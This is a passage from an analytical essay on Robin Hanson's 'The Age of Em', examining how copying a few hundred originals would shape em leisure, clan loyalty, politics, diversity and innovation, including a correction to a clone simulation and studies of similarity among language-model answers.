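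Hanson and Caplan both assume that competition will favour the most productive combination of originals, tweaks, training and management. They disagree about who chooses the originals, and by what measure. An em who can refuse to be copied will found a large clan only if the terms suit her. An owner who needs nobody's consent would compare output with the cost of keeping control, and might choose an obedient worker over a more productive one. Hanson asks Caplan to name any highly productive workers who are robot-like, and says the most productive people he knows are nothing like that. But those people succeeded in a labour market where they could leave, so they are good evidence about ems only if ems can leave too.

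### Tweaks and lost leisure

Employers might be able to make workers who never daydream instead of having to find them. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, points out that stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate. Their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to health, but an em has no body to harm, and its owner could limit the effect to one part of the brain or restore a backup if something went wrong. Researchers could also test tweaks on thousands of identical copies. Alexander worries most about employers controlling the brain's reward centres, which he considers worse than slavery. He fears that competition would eventually produce workers who thought only about the task in front of them and didn't want to think about anything else.

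In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that much of what looks like distraction is useful. Breaks make people more productive, apparently whatever their motivation, and a wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who focus only on their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, which love and sex help maintain. Alexander himself has a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays, and Hanson says the em economy would want to copy him much as he is. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson also argues that human minds have the advantage of fitting existing languages, firms and laws.

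All this evidence comes from untweaked brains. If people need breaks because they get tired, a tweak that prevented tiredness would make breaks unnecessary. Hanson's reply therefore depends on the book's assumption that useful tweaks remain limited, and he says he can't offer long-term assurances.

Copying could remove most leisure even without tweaks. In one of Alexander's examples, an em takes a holiday every day. Each morning the firm makes 1,000 copies of the em, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but 99.9 per cent of the ems are at work at any moment. An original who loved sailing could pass that love on to millions of copies, hardly any of whom would have time to sail.

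## Culture and diversity among a few large clans

Two copies of that sailor would remember the same first boat even if they had never met, and each could guess how the other would take bad news. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even identical twins. An em would know the few common clans by name and be wary of the rest. Much of the social life he describes follows from this familiarity.

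### Names, councils and records

A passage of the book that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions* describes what belonging to a large clan might be like. An em in such a clan has a whole "planet" of perhaps billions of "super-twins" to talk to or ask for help, and may feel like an expatriate among ems from other clans. It thinks less about its own personality and early life because so many others share them. Ems in virtual reality can change bodies at will, but a clan may still keep to one visual style so that outsiders remember it.

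Because clan members trust each other, Hanson also expects clans to raise finance, make purchases, negotiate over work and take part in politics as units, and to be liable for what their members do. His 1994 essay suggests that a lender could refuse any copy whose family included a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the family as a whole. Courts could hold every copy responsible for any one copy's offences, and the family could insure itself against the fines. Members would have a reason to watch each other, because one dishonest copy could cost the others money.

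Alexander illustrates the result with a bar full of Elon Musks. One Musk arrives with a friend, also a Musk, and the bartender, another Musk, already knows what they will order. Some copies of the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger come in. Each has met hundreds of Musks and knows which topics they enjoy, but the Musks in this bar belong to an older branch and lack many of the memories that shaped the Musks the pilots know. When a pilot complains about power cuts, a Musk offers to raise the matter with the Council of Musks.

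Alexander says he made up his examples from Hanson's more abstract descriptions, and the bar differs from those descriptions in one respect. Hanson thinks that clans would bond better if their members avoided meeting directly, and that having only one em from each clan in a social setting would keep relationships simple. Members of a copied team would also mostly socialise with each other. A typical em bar might therefore have one Musk, one Sullenberger and a few others, and a million other bars might have copies of the same guests.

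Like the pilots' small talk, romance relies on the experience of past copies. In another of Alexander's examples, a Musk who meets a copy of Taylor Swift looks up how often Swifts agree to go out with Musks (87.35 per cent of the time). Both clans' councils then advise the couple on the problems Musks and Swifts usually have. Hanson himself says that clan experience helps ems guess who would be a good and willing match. Ems could also see how their lives were likely to go by watching older copies in the same jobs, and a clan might coach its members through a voice in their heads.

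Such records would be accurate for one clan but might be of little use to others. Gwern Branwen makes this point about genetic clones in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*. A clan could run very precise medical trials on its own members, but the results might not hold for outsiders, so scientists would learn to "cure cancer in Mikes". A clan with a million past careers on file could advise its young members far better than one with fifty, which would give clans that were already large another advantage.

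### Favouritism and shifting coalitions

The loyalty that lets a clan borrow as a unit also tempts a manager to hire her own copies over better candidates. Hanson considers this a worse problem than family nepotism today, and expects ems to need strong policies against it. He thinks it would especially reduce the reliability of professional experts, so ems would depend on them less.

Hanson compares em clans to family clans. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, but industrial economies had to suppress them because strong clans discouraged people from moving to cities, changing jobs and cooperating fairly with other families. Em firms and cities would have similar reasons not to depend too much on any one clan.

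Politics would be harder to protect. If the sizes of 300 clans were proportional to 1/rank, as in the earlier illustration, the 13 largest would contain just over half of all ems. Thirteen leaders can strike a bargain far more easily than billions of voters, but the bargain may not last. If the winners divide a budget, the clans left out can offer one of them a bigger share to change sides. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities, and use up a lot of resources through lobbying and changes of policy. Giving each em one vote would work badly when some ems run thousands of times faster than others. He thinks votes weighted by speed could work, though they would require intrusive monitoring.

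### What poverty would do anyway

Some of the em culture that Hanson describes has little to do with the number of clans. He expects poverty to bring back farmer-like values, including honour, order, hierarchy, work and religion, with less weight on leisure, travel and variety. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he also argues that capitalism could drive cultural evolution among ems or other AIs, even if they were not copies of a few hundred people.

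If a million people had founded the em population and competition still kept wages close to the cost of hardware, ems would be just as poor, so the farmer-like values should still appear. With a trillion ems, the average clan would have a million members, so clans could still borrow together, police themselves and study past careers. But nobody could know a million types by name, and 13 clans could not control a city unless they were much larger than the rest. Clan loyalty therefore depends on copying, while widespread familiarity and coalition politics depend on a small number of clans holding most of the jobs.

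Conformity is harder to attribute to one cause. According to the *Reason* review, Hanson expects em society to be more conformist and communal than ours because ems would mostly keep company with near-copies of themselves and colleagues from long-established clans. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson gives other reasons to expect a single world culture, including cheaper travel and communication, a stronger division of labour and more concentration in cities. These would apply however many people were originally copied.

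### Variety between clans, within clans and within teams

Diversity among ems can come from differences between clans, from different experiences within a clan, or from firms putting different kinds of em on the same team. Having few founders would affect each of these differently.

Differences between clans would preserve most human variation on traits that employers ignore. If the originals are effectively a random sample of humans on such a trait, the variance among ems is on average 1 − 1/N of the human variance, where N is the effective number of clans. That is 99.7 per cent for 300 equal clans and about 96 per cent in the 1/rank case. However, this variation would come from fewer distinct people. In the 1/rank case, two ems picked at random would have the same original about 4 per cent of the time.

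A simulation in Branwen's essay seems to show a larger loss. He drew a million people from a normal distribution with an SD of 1 and gave each 100 genetic clones. He set heritability (h², the share of the variance due to genes) at 0.5. The clones had an SD of 0.77, and Branwen concluded that diversity falls by this measure.

The fall comes from the spread that Branwen's code assigns to clones of the same person. If genes account for half the variance, everything else accounts for the other half, so those clones should have an SD of √(1 − h²), or 0.71. The code uses 1 − √h², or 0.29, which makes the total SD √(0.5 + 0.29²), or 0.77. The correct figure makes it √(0.5 + 0.5), or 1, so the clones vary as much as the people they came from. In a second run, Branwen left out everyone within 0.35 SD of the average, and the clones' SD rose to 0.88. With the same correction it would be about 1.09,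 so even mild selection for unusual people would make the clones more varied than the original population.

Genetic clones also share no memories. They live separate lives, which account for half the variance in the corrected model. Two ems are identical at the moment of copying, so differences within a clan can come only from what happens to the copies afterwards.

How much the copies in a clan diverge depends on how long they last and what they do. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says that copies who have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind with all their skills. The copy that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than the specialist. Long-lived specialists would therefore have good reason to stay different. But most ems at any moment would be spurs, which are short-lived copies, and a copy that lasts an hour has hardly any time to change. Hanson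 also expects ems to want productivity to vary a lot among trainees and very little among workers, so selecting the best trainees would reduce the clan's diversity again.

In 1994 Hanson suggested that copies would try to differ from each other. He wrote that identical twins who live together are much more different than twins raised apart, and inferred that an upload with a million copies "should try all the harder to be different somehow", even in its values. He cited no source for the claim about twins, but studies of separated twins tend to find that twins raised together are at least as alike in personality as twins raised apart, and somewhat more alike in intelligence. The Age of Em gives less weight to copies' efforts to differ. Its ems feel secure in their clan identity and put more energy into identifying with their job, team and associates.

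Teams might supply most of the variety in an em's daily life. Hanson expects team members to be similar in features such as age but to differ in thinking style and sources of information. Choosing five clans out of 300 allows about 20 billion different teams, and a team can combine one clan's patience with another's inventiveness. But firms would copy the most productive teams whole, so a million teams could have copies of the same five members. These teams would be nearly identical at first, though Hanson thinks they would quickly create distinct cultures.

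### New ideas from familiar minds

Hanson conceded early on that copies might do worse in creative trades. The same concern applies to any work that benefits from second opinions. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the judgements of a million copies removes no more error than averaging those of two independent people. Adding a second clan would help far more than adding another million copies of the first.

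Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that most research that aids innovation is applied, so em innovation should consist mostly of many small improvements that arise in practice. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan asked why this pattern would not reverse if the innovators were so alike. Hanson replied that he had cited evidence that most past innovation came from small steps, and that he couldn't see what Caplan was thinking.

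Caplan may have meant that copies would all notice the same small improvements, and so find fewer than an equal number of different people would. That is plausible for copies in identical jobs. But many small improvements depend on local circumstances, such as a faulty machine or a customer's odd request, and copies in a million workplaces would meet different problems. Having few kinds of mind seems more likely to reduce large innovations, which may need someone who thinks differently from everyone else. In that case small steps would matter even more, as Hanson expects, though total innovation could still fall. Hanson also thinks innovation would matter less to growth than it does now, because an em economy would grow mainly by adding workers and hardware.

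Language models provide some evidence about how copies think, since companies already run many copies of a few models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, and scored the answers' similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that answers expressing different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 because they respond to the same prompt. Pairs of answers in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas, so a smaller effect remains. Neither team measured how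 alike human answers are. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with 102 people on three creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

These results transfer only partly to ems. Different models may give similar answers because developers trained them on overlapping data, whereas two clans would descend from people who had led separate lives. A single model is more like a clan, but its 50 answers all start from the same state, while a long-lived em remembers its work and changes. The closest match among ems is a group of spurs copied at the same moment and given the same task. Varying their instructions might make their answers more diverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48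 to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.
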